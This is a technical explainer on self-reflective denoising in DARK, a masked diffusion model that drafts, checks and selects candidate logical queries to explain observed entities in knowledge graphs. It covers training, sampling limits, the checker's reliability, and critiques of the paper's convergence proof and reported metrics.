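# Self-reflective denoising: checking candidate explanations at each step of generation

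## Explaining an observation and checking the explanation

In self-reflective denoising, a generative model uses many steps to build an explanation for known facts. At regular intervals, it drafts several complete versions, works out what each would imply, compares those implications with the facts, and continues from the version that fits best. Gao, Bai and colleagues introduced the method in *Unifying Deductive and Abductive Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs with Masked Diffusion Model* (2025) as part of DARK, a model that reasons over databases of linked facts.

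Suppose such a database covers the world's countries, and a user enters Denmark, Norway and Sweden and wants a description that picks out these three and no others. The model drafts four descriptions, each a combination of two conditions. (The example is invented, though the facts in it are real.)

| Candidate | Countries that satisfy it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nordic Council member state, and founding member of NATO | Denmark, Iceland, Norway | 0.50 |
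| Nordic Council member state, and land border with Finland | Norway, Sweden | 0.67 |
| Nordic Council member state, and member of the EU | Denmark, Finland, Sweden | 0.50 |
| Member of the EU, and land border with Norway | Finland, Sweden | 0.25 |

The description that mentions Finland comes closest, because it misses Denmark but adds no other country. The model keeps part of that draft, for example the Nordic Council condition, and leaves the rest open. A few steps later it drafts again, and one candidate reads "Nordic Council member state, and monarchy". Only Denmark, Norway and Sweden satisfy this description.

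The loop alternates between abduction, which infers a hypothesis that would explain an observation, and deduction, which derives the conclusion of a hypothesis. Here, abduction goes from three countries to a description, and deduction goes from a description to the countries that satisfy it. Abduction of this sort rarely has a single right answer. "Monarchy whose currency is a krone or krona" also returns Denmark, Norway and Sweden, and nothing in the observation favours one description over the other. In deduction, a description has exactly one set of answers for a fixed set of facts, so a system can test a description with a routine calculation even though guessing it is hard and open-ended.

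The test is useful because plausible hypotheses often fail it. *One Hypothesis Is Not Enough* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a later paper about a system named HypoAgent, gives an example in which the observation is three basketball players and the user wants an explanation involving the Houston Rockets. "Players who played for the Rockets and won the MVP award" sounds right and follows the request, but the players who satisfy it are not those three. Passing the test proves less than failing it, since rival hypotheses can pass too, and philosophers have long argued over how much a good match supports an explanation.

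### Knowledge graphs, queries and the Jaccard score

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples: an entity, a relation and another entity, such as (Norway, member of, Nordic Council). Drawn on paper, the entities are dots and the relations are labelled arrows between them. A hypothesis about such a graph takes the form of a query, a logical formula with one open slot, and its conclusion is the set of entities that make the formula true when they fill the slot. The best of the four drafts above looks like this:

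$$Q(x) = \text{memberOf}(x, \text{Nordic Council}) \wedge \text{borders}(x, \text{Finland})$$

Besides "and", a query can use "or", "not" and "there exists". With "there exists", a query can refer to an entity without naming it. For example, "countries that border some member of the EU" requires a second country *y* but doesn't specify which one. Gao and colleagues took DARK's queries from 13 fixed patterns and limited each observation to 32 entities. The simplest pattern is a single relation, and the more elaborate ones have three conditions, one of which is negated.

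To compare a query's answers *A* with the observation *O*, DARK uses the Jaccard score, the number of entities the two sets share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A, O) = \frac{|A \cap O|}{|A \cup O|}$$

The Finland query shares Norway and Sweden with the observation, and the two sets together contain three countries, so it scores 2/3. The NATO query also shares two countries, but it misses Sweden and adds Iceland, so the two sets together contain four countries and it scores 2/4. A query that every country satisfies would cover the observation completely but score below 0.02. HypoAgent's evaluation also reports a more lenient measure, the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared countries by the size of the smaller set. The Finland query scores 1 on that measure despite missing Denmark. Jaccard is the better choice for a description that should fit these entities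 and no others.

### What the graph leaves out

No existing knowledge graph records every true fact, so DARK distinguishes the observed graph, which holds the facts available to the system, from the complete graph, the larger set of true facts that includes it. DARK also adopts the open-world assumption, which treats a fact missing from the observed graph as unknown rather than false. It defines the best hypothesis as the query whose answers *on the complete graph* come closest to the observation. This target is awkward because the system has no access to the complete graph.

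A single missing fact can make a query return the wrong answers. If the observed graph lacks the fact that Norway is a monarchy, then "Nordic Council member state, and monarchy" returns only Denmark and Sweden. It scores 2/3, the same as the Finland query, so the right description ties with a mediocre one. With negation, a missing fact can add a wrong answer. "Nordic Council member state, and not a member of the EU" should return Iceland and Norway, but if Denmark's EU membership is missing from the graph, the query also returns Denmark.

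The open-world assumption, that a missing fact is unknown rather than false, does not fix these problems. An ordinary graph search has to return something, and it treats missing facts as false. In HypoAgent, for example, the answers to a negated query are all the entities in a fixed snapshot of the graph that do not satisfy the query without its negation. The assumption instead helps in interpreting scores, since a low score may mean either a bad hypothesis or a gap in the records.

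Experimenters imitate an incomplete graph by hiding facts on purpose. DARK and HypoAgent both split the facts of each graph 8:1:1. The training graph holds the first portion, and the test graph holds all three and stands in for the complete graph. For HypoAgent, Gao and colleagues also chose test cases in which the query behind the observation has answers on the test graph that it lacks on the training graph. Even that query therefore scores below 1 when run on the training graph.

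### Why the method uses masked diffusion

A masked diffusion model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over many rounds, in any order. In each round, called a denoising step, the network predicts a token (a word or symbol) for every blank. The sampling procedure then makes a binary decision for each blank, either fixing the predicted token in place or leaving the position blank for the next round (Hersche, Moor-Smith and colleagues, 2025, *Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models*).

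DARK puts the query and its answers side by side in one row, so the same network can do both abduction and deduction. For abduction, the network is given the answers and fills in the blank query, and for deduction it does the reverse. During generation, DARK uses this network to predict a candidate's answers instead of looking them up in the graph.

The technique also works outside knowledge graphs. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) showed that a plain version, trained well, predicts text almost as well as conventional language models. Google DeepMind has since converted a conventional model with 25 billion parameters to a related form of diffusion, which starts from random tokens instead of blanks. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the converted model generates blocks of 256 tokens in around 12 passes through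 the network.

People are usually interested in these models for their speed. Self-reflective denoising instead uses the predictions that an ordinary denoising step would discard. At each step, the network predicts every blank, even when the procedure will keep only one or two of those predictions. Filling in all the blanks therefore gives a complete draft of the query from the first step onward, and the draft's conclusion can be compared with the observation.

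Early drafts can be poor because the model chooses what goes in each position without taking account of its choices for other positions in the same step, as the DiffusionGemma report explains. If "member of the Nordic Council" and "borders Finland" are about equally likely, the model may combine them into "borders the Nordic Council". This is one reason to draft several candidates and check them before going on.

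Most language models, by contrast, write from left to right, with each token depending on those before it. Halfway through, such a model has produced something like "Nordic Council member state, and", which is unfinished. One could run the finished condition by itself, but the score of a part is a poor guide to the score of the whole. For example, "monarchy" alone returns more than forty countries and scores below 0.1, yet the right description needs it. HypoAgent, whose query generator also writes from left to right, runs fragments of a finished query to find out where it went wrong. The paper warns that a branch that scores low by itself can still be necessary, and HypoAgent ranks only complete queries.

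A left-to-right model could also complete its sentence several times from the halfway point and test the results. Each completion takes one model call per missing token, whereas a masked diffusion model fills all the blanks in a single call, though the resulting draft is cruder.

### Where the term comes from

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the task of abduction over knowledge graphs in *Advancing Abductive Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs through Complex Logical Hypothesis Generation*, along with a system called AbductiveKGR, which writes the query from left to right. They used reinforcement learning to improve the generator during training, but in use the system wrote a query and stopped. *Controllable Logical Hypothesis Generation for Abductive Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs*, from an overlapping group, explains that many of the hypotheses a single observation allows are redundant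 or irrelevant to the user. Its system, CtrlHGen, addresses this by letting the user demand a particular entity, relation or logical pattern, but it still generates each hypothesis in a single pass.

DARK appeared in October 2025 and was presented at the ACM Web Conference in 2026. It moved the check inside the generation process. The introduction describes a check at each denoising step, but the algorithm reflects only at every *k*-th step, where *k* is adjustable. Experiments on this interval used 64 denoising steps, four candidates, and values of *k* from 1 to 16.

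"Self-reflective" is a loose label that researchers working on images had already used for other procedures. *Zigzag Diffusion Sampling* (Bai, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses "diffusion self-reflection" to mean alternating between removing noise from an image and running the process in reverse. *Self-Reflective Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion-based Image Reasoning Generation* (Pan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a "reflective denoising process" in which the model finishes an image, a reward model scores it, and the next round begins by adding noise to it again. The scoring happens only after the image is finished because half-finished images are too noisy to score accurately. DARK can check earlier because a drafted query, even a wrong one, has a definite conclusion as long as it is well formed.

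*Multi-Turn Reflective Masking Elicits Reasoning in Mask Diffusion Models* describes a newer method with a similar name, *reflective masking*, which trains a model to turn doubtful tokens back into blanks and predict them again. DARK never changes a token once it is fixed. In DARK, reflection means drafting, deriving, comparing and choosing.

### How this differs from best-of-N

The familiar way to spend extra computation on a better answer is best-of-N, which generates N complete answers independently and picks one at the end. It can pick by majority vote. In an example from the survey *Generative to Agentic AI* (2025), a model produces the answers 4, 8, 7 and 4, so the final answer is 4. Alternatively, a checker can score each answer and pick the highest-scoring one. Given the four drafts about the Nordic countries, best-of-N would return the Finland query, which scored 0.67, and stop.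 Self-reflective denoising makes the same choice but uses it as the starting point for the next drafts, which can keep the correct part of a half-right candidate.

This is not always an advantage. With twenty independent attempts instead of four, best-of-N might well have found the monarchy query. Also, if the model chooses a bad candidate, the drafts that descend from it share whatever the model kept, including any mistakes, which can't happen with independent attempts.

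Some methods fall in between, checking candidates early but not using the survivors to generate new ones. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (2026) describes a generator that starts four samples, drops two partway through a 50-step process and drops a third a little later. This takes about 120 passes, compared with 200 for finishing all four. In *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing* (2026), a checker scores candidates after a few steps, the system finishes only the best of them, and a separate judge makes the final choice. Both methods save computation by dropping unpromising candidates early.

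The closest measured comparison on knowledge graphs comes from HypoAgent, which runs a finished query, diagnoses its faults and revises it for up to three rounds. On BioKG, a biomedical graph, a single query from the CtrlHGen generator averaged a Jaccard score of 0.718, the best of three independent queries averaged 0.758, and HypoAgent reached 0.885. On DBpedia50, a general-knowledge graph, the corresponding figures were 0.781, 0.810 and 0.945. Revision improved the scores much more than repeated sampling did, but the comparison was uneven because HypoAgent also used a large language model and a search of the graph around the observed entities. Gao and colleagues note that they matched the number of independent queries to HypoAgent's rounds, not to the total number of candidates it considered. HypoAgent also revises only finished queries, whereas DARK intervenes while a query is still being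 generated. No published comparison tests DARK against best-of-N.

HypoAgent also uses more of the information from each check. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026), a paper on checking in language models generally, distinguishes between the ranking of candidates that a check produces and the evidence it gives about what is wrong with each. Methods that only select use the ranking and discard the evidence. DARK is one of these methods, although it selects many times. Checking the Finland query yields a score of 0.67 and shows that Denmark is the missing country. DARK uses the score to choose a draft but does not pass the information about Denmark to the generator. HypoAgent passes such details to the component that writes the revision.

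## How the model drafts candidate explanations

A check can only choose among the drafts the generator writes, so the loop depends first on the generator. DARK's generator is a fairly small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has 10 layers, 8 attention heads and a hidden size of 768, meaning that it represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. Its input is a single row of tokens: a start marker, the query, a separator, the observed entities and an end marker.

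Ordinary language models have a causal mask, which hides everything to the right of each position. Gao and colleagues removed it, so the model can use the whole row to predict any position. Abduction requires this access because the query is on the left of the row and the evidence for it is on the right. Surplus positions hold end markers, so the network can produce a short sequence by predicting end markers for the blanks it doesn't need.

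### Learning to fill blanks

The training data are complete pairs of a query and its answers. Training damages each pair and then grades the network on the repair. A time *t* between 0 (intact) and 1 (all blank) sets the amount of damage:

$$p_t(x_i^t \mid x_i^0) = \begin{cases} \alpha_t & \text{if } x_i^t = x_i^0 \\ 1-\alpha_t & \text{if } x_i^t = M \end{cases}$$

Here $x_i^0$ is the original token at position *i*, $x_i^t$ is the token there at time *t*, and *M* is the blank. The schedule $\alpha_t$ is the probability that a token has not been blanked by time *t*, and it falls from 1 to 0 as *t* rises. With the simplest schedule, $\alpha_t = 1 - t$, each token has a 60% chance of being blank at *t* = 0.6. Positions are blanked independently, so the probability of a whole damaged row is the product of the probabilities at each position.

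The network then assigns probabilities to the tokens that might belong in each blank, and the loss penalises it for doubting the right ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,w(t)\sum_{n}\mathbf{1}[x_n^t = M]\,\log p_\theta(x_n^0 \mid X^t)\right]$$

$X^t$ is the damaged row, and $p_\theta(x_n^0 \mid X^t)$ is the probability that the network, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the original token at position *n*. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for blanks and 0 elsewhere, so only blanks add to the loss. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over random ways of damaging the row, and $w(t)$ is a weight that depends on the amount of damage. Before weighting, a blank adds about 0.11 to the loss if the network gives the right token a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if the probability is 0.5.

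DARK's weight $w(t)$ is slightly odd because it lies between 0 and 1, whereas *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard weight as 1/*t*, which is never below 1. Unless the two differ only by a constant factor, DARK's loss is not guaranteed to be the upper bound on the negative log-likelihood that Gao and colleagues describe. This probably matters little in practice, because the weight changes how much training emphasizes each level of damage but not the best prediction at each level.

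Training has two phases of 200 epochs (passes through the data) each, followed by a short stage of reinforcement learning that rewards a high Jaccard score. In the first phase, blanks can fall anywhere, so a row might lose a relation from the query and two entities from the answers. This teaches the network which queries and answers go together. In the second phase, blanks fall only on the query or only on the answers, as they do when the network is in use.

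Training still differs from generation because a damaged row in training always contains fragments of a *correct* query, whereas during generation the fragments come from the network's own earlier predictions. Kuleshov and colleagues describe this gap as a general property of standard diffusion training. Suppose the observation is Denmark, Norway and Sweden, and the generator has already fixed "and land border with Finland". No query that requires such a border can return Denmark, so training never included such a row, and the network has to guess the remaining blanks from a partial query that contradicts the observation.

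### From a partly blank query to several complete ones

Generation runs the damage in reverse. A step from time *t* to an earlier time *s* leaves every filled token alone. For a blank, the rule is

$$q(x_i^s \mid X^t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1-\alpha_s}{1-\alpha_t} & \text{if } x_i^s = M \\[2ex] \dfrac{\alpha_s-\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\;\tilde{x}_i(v) & \text{if } x_i^s = v \end{cases}$$

where $\tilde{x}_i(v)$ is the probability that the network gives to token *v* at position *i* after reading the whole row. In the simple schedule with 64 steps, a blank has a 1 in 64 chance of being filled at the first step, 1 in 32 halfway through, and certainty at the last. For a query of ten tokens, only about one step in seven fixes anything at all.

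Gwak, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Masked Diffusion Large Language Models*, divide a denoising step into predicting probabilities for the blanks, selecting which blanks to fill, and committing tokens to them. DARK drafts its candidates between the prediction and the commitment. It draws one token for each blank from the predicted probabilities to form a complete query, and repeats this *p* times to get *p* candidates. The draws have to be random because taking the most probable token for every blank would produce the same query each time.

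### Likely tokens that do not fit together

Suppose the row so far reads "Nordic Council member state, and ___ ___", with a relation missing and then an entity. The network considers two endings equally likely, "borders Finland" and "member of the EU". Its prediction for the relation is therefore an even split between "borders" and "member of", and its prediction for the entity is an even split between "Finland" and "the EU". A draft draws the two separately, with these results:

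| | Finland | the EU |
|---|---|---|
| **borders** | 25% | 25% |
| **member of** | 25% | 25% |

Half the drafts are useless, because no country is a member of Finland and a graph that records borders between countries has no border with the EU. Both predictions were exactly right for their own blanks, but the draft lost the link between them.

Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?*, measure the loss as the *total correlation* of the tokens, which is the uncertainty of each token taken separately, added up, minus the uncertainty of the combination:

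$$C = \sum_i H(Y_i) - H(Y_1,\dots,Y_n)$$

*H* is entropy in bits, and an even choice between two options has an entropy of one bit. In the table, the relation, the entity and the choice between the two sensible endings each have an entropy of one bit, so *C* = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

Asadov and colleagues estimated *C* for blocks of four neighbouring tokens in four diffusion language models. In three of the models, it averaged about 1.7 bits when only the block was blank and about 5 bits when the rest of the text was blank too. At 5 bits, drawing the tokens independently makes a typical coherent combination around 32 times rarer than it should be, compared with roughly 3 times at 1.7 bits. The fourth model had lower figures, but its estimate is less meaningful because its predictions were the least consistent with one another. These measurements were made on prose and code, so the numbers may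 differ for queries. *C* should still be higher when most of the query is blank, since a relation and its entity depend heavily on each other and there is little other text to determine them.

Better training would not fix this. *Adaptation to Intrinsic Dependence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) separates the error caused by an imperfect network from the error caused by filling several blanks at once, which persists even when the network's probability for every token is exact. More steps do help, because once "borders" is filled in, the network uses it on the next pass and puts nearly all its probability on "Finland". *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (Feng, Geng and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for simple languages in which each word depends on the few before it, a masked diffusion model can reach near-optimal perplexity, roughly a measure of fluency,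 in a number of steps that doesn't grow with the length of the text. It also constructs a language in which the number of steps must grow in proportion to length if the whole sequence has to be correct. This worst case doesn't apply to all languages, but a query resembles it because one wrong relation can change the entire set of answers.

DARK's final query is less affected by this than the drafts are. Over the 64 steps of the simple schedule, any two of its tokens have a 1 in 64 chance of being fixed in the same step. So the row may lead to a good query even when all four drafts made from it are poor.

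### Varied drafts early, near-copies late

The number of remaining blanks affects how much the drafts differ and how often they are right. As a rough example, suppose every token fixed so far is correct, and for each remaining blank the network gives a probability of 0.8 to the right token and 0.2 to a single wrong one.

| Blanks left | Chance that one draft is right | Chance that four drafts are identical |
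|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.17 | less than 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.41 |

The drafts at the top of the table vary widely, but most are wrong. Further down they become more accurate and more alike, until most are right and there is often only one distinct draft to choose. This pattern is stronger in real networks because their confidence tends to grow as the row fills up. When one blank is left and the most likely option has a probability of 0.95, four drafts are identical 81% of the time.

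Experiments on language models support this picture. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt for a short stretch of the process, and moved that stretch from early to late across 100 prompts. Early noise changed what the text meant, while late noise mostly changed its wording. *Latent Refinement Decoding* (2025) reports that the predictions at successive steps move steadily closer to the final output. However, *Denoising Time Matters* also found that average uncertainty over the remaining blanks goes up as well as down. The models in that study fill the easy blanks first, so the last few can be the contested ones.

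How early the answer settles depends heavily on how a model fills its blanks. In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave school mathematics problems to LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, and recorded when the right answer first became its top prediction. When the model kept its most confident tokens at each step, this happened within the first quarter of the steps in 7.9% of cases and within the first half in 24.2%. When it kept tokens at random, the figures were 88.5% and 97.2%. These figures cover only runs that ended with the right answer, so they don't measure accuracy. The block sizes also differed, as the confident version worked through the text in blocks of 32 tokens and the random version treated all 256 tokens as one block.

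DARK's formula fills blanks at random, so it is closer to the setting where answers appeared early. It is far from certain that queries behave like word problems, but if they do, most of the choice between hypotheses happens in the first quarter of the steps, when drafts are least coherent.

### The limit on what selection can find

Let *q* be the chance that a single draft is right. Drafts made from the same row are independent draws, so the chance that at least one of *p* drafts is right is

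$$1-(1-q)^p$$

With *q* = 0.1 and four drafts, the chance that at least one draft is right is 34%. In the other 66% of cases, even a perfect checker has no right draft to choose. Raising the chance to 90% would take 22 drafts, or 230 if *q* = 0.01.

The other 66% can still help, since a draft with one good condition and one bad one can move the row forward, as the Nordic Council condition did in the opening example. But if the row already holds a token that no correct query could contain, *q* is zero and no number of drafts will help, because DARK never changes a token once it is fixed. For the same reason, the 256 drafts produced by reflecting at all 64 steps with four candidates are far from independent.

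When *q* varies between observations, the average success rate is also lower than the simple formula predicts from the average *q*. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, write the average as $1-\mathbb{E}[(1-q)^p]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ runs over problems of different difficulty. Suppose half the observations have *q* = 0.2 and the rest have *q* = 0. The average *q* is 0.1, as before, but sixteen drafts now succeed 49% of the time, where the simple formula predicts 81%. More drafts cannot raise the rate above 50%, because they never succeed on the observations with *q* = 0.

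Real collections of problems behave somewhat like this. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that the failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average failure rate across problems falls more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because some problems have tiny success rates. Meir and colleagues note that the exponent is commonly below 1. If it is one half, halving the average failure rate takes four times as many attempts.

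More variety among the drafts can raise the odds without raising *p*, and that variety depends on the details of the sampler. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) found that a diffusion language model free to fill blanks in any order solved mostly a *subset* of the problems that the same model solved left to right, even with 1,024 attempts at each. *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (Jeon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the loss to a common sampling rule. The rule draws a token for every blank and then keeps only the draw with the highest probability, so an unlikely token is kept only if every other blank also drew something unlikely. Suppose there are 128 blanks and the most likely token in each has a probability of just 0.1. A less likely token should be drawn 90% of the time, but the rule keeps one at the first step only about once in 700,000 tries. A small change, choosing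 the blank first and then drawing its token, brought coverage back to about the left-to-right level.

DARK's formula chooses blanks without regard to the tokens drawn for them, so as written it avoids this problem. A developer who adds the loop to an off-the-shelf diffusion language model may well run into it. Other remedies deliberately add variety. Jeon and colleagues fill the most uncertain blank first, and *Denoising Time Matters* perturbs the prompt during the early steps, which raised a measure of difference in meaning among ten LLaDA samples from 25.8 to 36.0. Either could suit a reflection step, provided that the benefit of the extra variety outweighs any drop in *q*.

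### DARK's convergence theorem

Gao and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee for the generator. Their theorem uses KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Averaged over the given queries or observations, the divergence between the model's outputs and those the complete graph would warrant is at most the sum of four terms. The first comes from the starting state and shrinks exponentially as the damage process runs longer. The second is the network's prediction error. The third comes from dividing generation into a finite number of steps and is inversely proportional to that number. The fourth comes from facts missing from the observed graph, and training and sampling cannot remove it.

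The bound includes neither the number of candidates nor the reflection interval. The theorem concerns a plain masked diffusion model, so the bound would hold whether selection improved the output or made it worse.

A more basic problem with the proof is that it assumes KL divergence obeys the triangle inequality, which it generally does not. The proof begins by splitting the error in two, claiming that the divergence from the model to the complete graph is no greater than the divergence from the model to the observed graph plus the divergence from the observed graph to the complete one. Suppose there are two possible outputs, and the probability of one of them is 50% according to the model, 10% according to the observed graph and 1% according to the complete graph. The divergence from the model to the complete graph is then 2.33 bits, while the other two divergences add up to only 0.95 bits.

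The direction of the divergence is also a problem. DARK takes its main lemma from Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Absorb and Converge*, who bounded the divergence from the data to the model, up to constant factors. DARK restates the bound with the data and the model swapped. In that order, the divergence is infinite whenever the model gives any probability to an output that the target rules out. In deduction, the complete graph rules out every set of answers but one, and a network of this type normally gives every token some probability, so the divergence is normally infinite.

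A weaker version of the theorem could probably still be proved by keeping the original direction and measuring the error by total variation distance. Unlike KL divergence, this distance obeys the triangle inequality, and a bound on KL divergence also bounds it. *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) separately supports the claim that more steps help. It proves that sampling error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps, from a starting level set by how much information the tokens share. That reduction benefits the finished query but not a draft that fills all its blanks in one step.

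## How the checker tests a candidate

To check a candidate, DARK copies the query out of the draft, puts blanks where the observed entities would go, and has the network that wrote the draft fill them in. The draft whose predicted entities have the highest Jaccard score against the observation wins. In symbols, slightly simplified from Gao and colleagues:

$$\hat{X}_O^{(i)} = f_\theta\big(\hat{X}_Q^{(i)}, M\big), \qquad i^* = \arg\max_{i}\; J\big(\hat{X}_O^{(i)}, X_O\big)$$

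Here $\hat{X}_Q^{(i)}$ is the query in draft *i*, *M* stands for the blanks, $f_\theta$ is the network, $\hat{X}_O^{(i)}$ is the predicted conclusion, $X_O$ is the observation, and $i^*$ is the winning draft. The blanks are needed because a network that could see the observation could copy it.

For example, the draft "Nordic Council member state, and land border with Finland" gets its true score of 0.67 if the network fills the blanks with Norway and Sweden. But the network may well add Denmark, because Denmark, Norway and Sweden occur together in many facts. The draft then scores a perfect 1, although Denmark has no border with Finland.

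The network also predicts all the answers in a single pass, so they can conflict just as the tokens of a drafted query can. If the training data list answers in no fixed order, the network gives Norway and Sweden equal probability in each of the first two blanks, and drawing the blanks separately produces the same country twice half the time. The predicted set then contains only one country, and the score falls to 0.33. A fixed order, such as alphabetical, would remove most of this problem, but the paper does not specify one.

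### A prediction called deduction

DARK's network checks a candidate by producing the answers that its training makes most likely, without looking up any facts. A high score therefore means only that the network predicts a match. Gao and colleagues call this check deductive reasoning, but unlike a valid deduction from true premises, it doesn't guarantee that its conclusion is true.

DARK runs exact searches of the graph, but not during generation. In the reinforcement learning stage, it searches the training graph to find each query's answers, which determine the reward. In the final evaluation, it searches the test graph to score the finished hypothesis. The published Jaccard scores are therefore exact, even though the checks during generation were not.

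### How accurate the predictions are

Gao and colleagues tested the network's deduction separately by giving it queries and grading its answers. Their main measure was mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which assumes that a system ranks every entity in the graph from most to least likely. Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?*, give the formula as

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \frac{1}{|E_q|}\sum_{t \in E_q} \frac{1}{\text{rank}(q,t)}$$

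where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of test queries and $E_q$ holds the correct answers to query *q*. Suppose the correct answers are Norway and Sweden, and a system ranks Norway first, Estonia second and Sweden third. Norway contributes 1. Sweden contributes 1/2 and not 1/3, because the usual "filtered" version ignores other correct answers that rank higher, as Brunink, Daza and colleagues (2025) explain in *Counting Still Counts*. The query scores 0.75, or 75 on the percentage scale that most papers use.

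The four systems compared with DARK were designed to answer queries. BetaE represents entities and queries as probability distributions, FuzzyQE uses fuzzy logic, Query2Particle represents a query as a set of points, and UltraQuery is a graph neural network built to work on graphs it was not trained on. FB15k-237 comes from Freebase, a general-knowledge graph, and WN18RR comes from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

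| MRR (%) | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | DBpedia50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaE | 24.4 | 25.6 | 22.2 |
| FuzzyQE | 26.6 | 29.8 | 22.3 |
| UltraQuery | 43.7 | 26.5 | 32.1 |
| Query2Particle | 34.8 | 34.1 | 35.1 |
| DARK | 42.0 | 38.7 | 38.9 |

DARK came first on two graphs and a close second on the third, a good result for a model that also has to generate hypotheses.

The other systems in the comparison score every entity, but DARK writes a list, so Gao and colleagues gave each listed entity a score of 1 and every other entity 0. This affects Hits@*k*, the share of cases in which a correct answer appears among the top *k*. On FB15k-237, BetaE's figure rises from 27.8% at *k* = 3 to 47.3% at *k* = 10, while DARK's rises only from 47.8% to 53.6%. Gao and colleagues suggest that DARK produces end markers too early, which shortens its list. The scoring probably contributes too, because DARK has to either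 list a doubtful answer or leave it out, while BetaE can rank it seventh.

Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. A correct answer in first place adds 1 to the sum that is averaged to get MRR, so MRR cannot be lower than Hits@1. But on WN18RR, DARK has an MRR of 38.7 and a Hits@1 of 42.3, and Query2Particle has 34.1 and 42.2. The mismatch on DBpedia50 is smaller. DARK's hit rates imply an MRR of at least 39.6, but the paper reports 38.9. A different treatment of ties might explain DARK's figures but probably not Query2Particle's. The two systems have nearly the same Hits@1 on WN18RR, so DARK's lead there may be smaller than the difference in MRR.

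### From ranking scores to reliable checks

The check may fail less often than an MRR of about 40 suggests. Gregucci and colleagues explain that standard benchmarks grade only the answers that depend on at least one fact missing from the training graph. If DARK's evaluation follows this convention, its MRR covers only the hardest part of the job, and the network may do much better on answers that the training graph already supports. The checker's task is also easier in one respect, because it only needs to rank the best of four drafts first. Underrating all four by the same amount would not change its choice.

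Checking is harder in other respects because the Jaccard score depends on the whole list of answers. If the network ends a list too early, the order of two drafts can be reversed. Suppose the observation has twelve entities and the right query returns all of them, but the network stops after listing six. That draft scores 0.50. A narrower query that returns only eight of the twelve scores 0.67 if the network lists all eight, so it ranks higher than the right query.

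The drafts also differ from the queries in the benchmark. The usual sampling method, which Gao and colleagues describe in the HypoAgent paper, starts with an entity and builds a query around it, so every sampled query has at least one answer. A draft such as "borders the Nordic Council" has none. An exact search would return an empty set and a score of 0, but a network trained on queries with answers will tend to predict some answers anyway, perhaps those of a similar query. Very broad drafts also differ from the training data, because a query like "monarchy" has more answers than any of DARK's training pairs.

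A more relevant test would check whether the network accepts the right entities and rejects the wrong ones. *One Model, Any Conjunctive Query* (2024) evaluates a query-answering system this way, using the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the system accepts. For DARK, the most useful figure would be how often the network and an exact search of the complete graph select the same draft, which Gao and colleagues do not report.

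### What other kinds of checker guarantee

Other systems use very different checkers, and a pass from one can mean much more than a pass from another.

| Checker | What a pass establishes | What it can check before the answer is finished |
|---|---|---|
| The generator itself | The network that wrote the answer also rates it highly | A draft with every blank filled in |
| A separate trained scorer | The answer resembles those that earned high marks in training | Single steps, or partly blank text if its training included such text |
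| A language model as judge | Another model rates the answer highly | Any part that is readable |
| A database query | The conclusion matches the recorded facts | Any complete condition |
| Program tests | The program gave the right output for the tested inputs | Any part that runs separately |
| A proof assistant | The statement follows from its axioms and definitions | Every finished step, with the gaps marked |

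DARK belongs in the first row, and so does the method of Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, which uses diffusion language models for mathematics and programming. PRISM fills every blank with its most probable token, puts the resulting draft into a prompt that asks whether it is correct, and allows only the answers "Yes" and "No". The score comes from the network's raw scores for the two words, $s_{\text{Yes}}$ and $s_{\text{No}}$:

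$$\Phi = \frac{e^{s_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{s_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{s_{\text{No}}}}$$

If "Yes" leads by 1, for example, the draft scores 0.73. Each check takes one extra model call but no extra network in memory. PRISM saves calls by waiting until the drafts make sense and then checking only at intervals. A model that misunderstands how to solve a problem may both write the mistake and approve it. DARK shares this weakness, but its check is somewhat stricter because the network has to name specific entities, which DARK compares with an observation that did not come from the network.

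A separate scorer may not share the generator's mistakes, but it needs training and takes up memory. *Test-Time Scaling with Diffusion Language Models via Reward-Guided Stitching* (2026) uses a ready-made process reward model, a network that grades the individual steps of a solution. The system splits a finished solution into steps, inserts a marker after each, and reads the probability the reward model assigns to each marker. One pass grades every step, so the system can keep good steps from an attempt that later went wrong.

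Unfinished solutions are harder to score. Most process reward models learn from text that is complete up to some point and then stops, and Bai and colleagues warn that these models' scores can be unreliable for text with gaps throughout. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) uses a scorer that estimates the *value* of a partly blank row, which is roughly the average reward its possible completions would receive. DARK scores one completion at a time. If half of a row's possible completions are excellent and half are worthless, DARK rates the row as excellent or worthless depending on which completion it scores, while an accurate value estimate falls in the middle.

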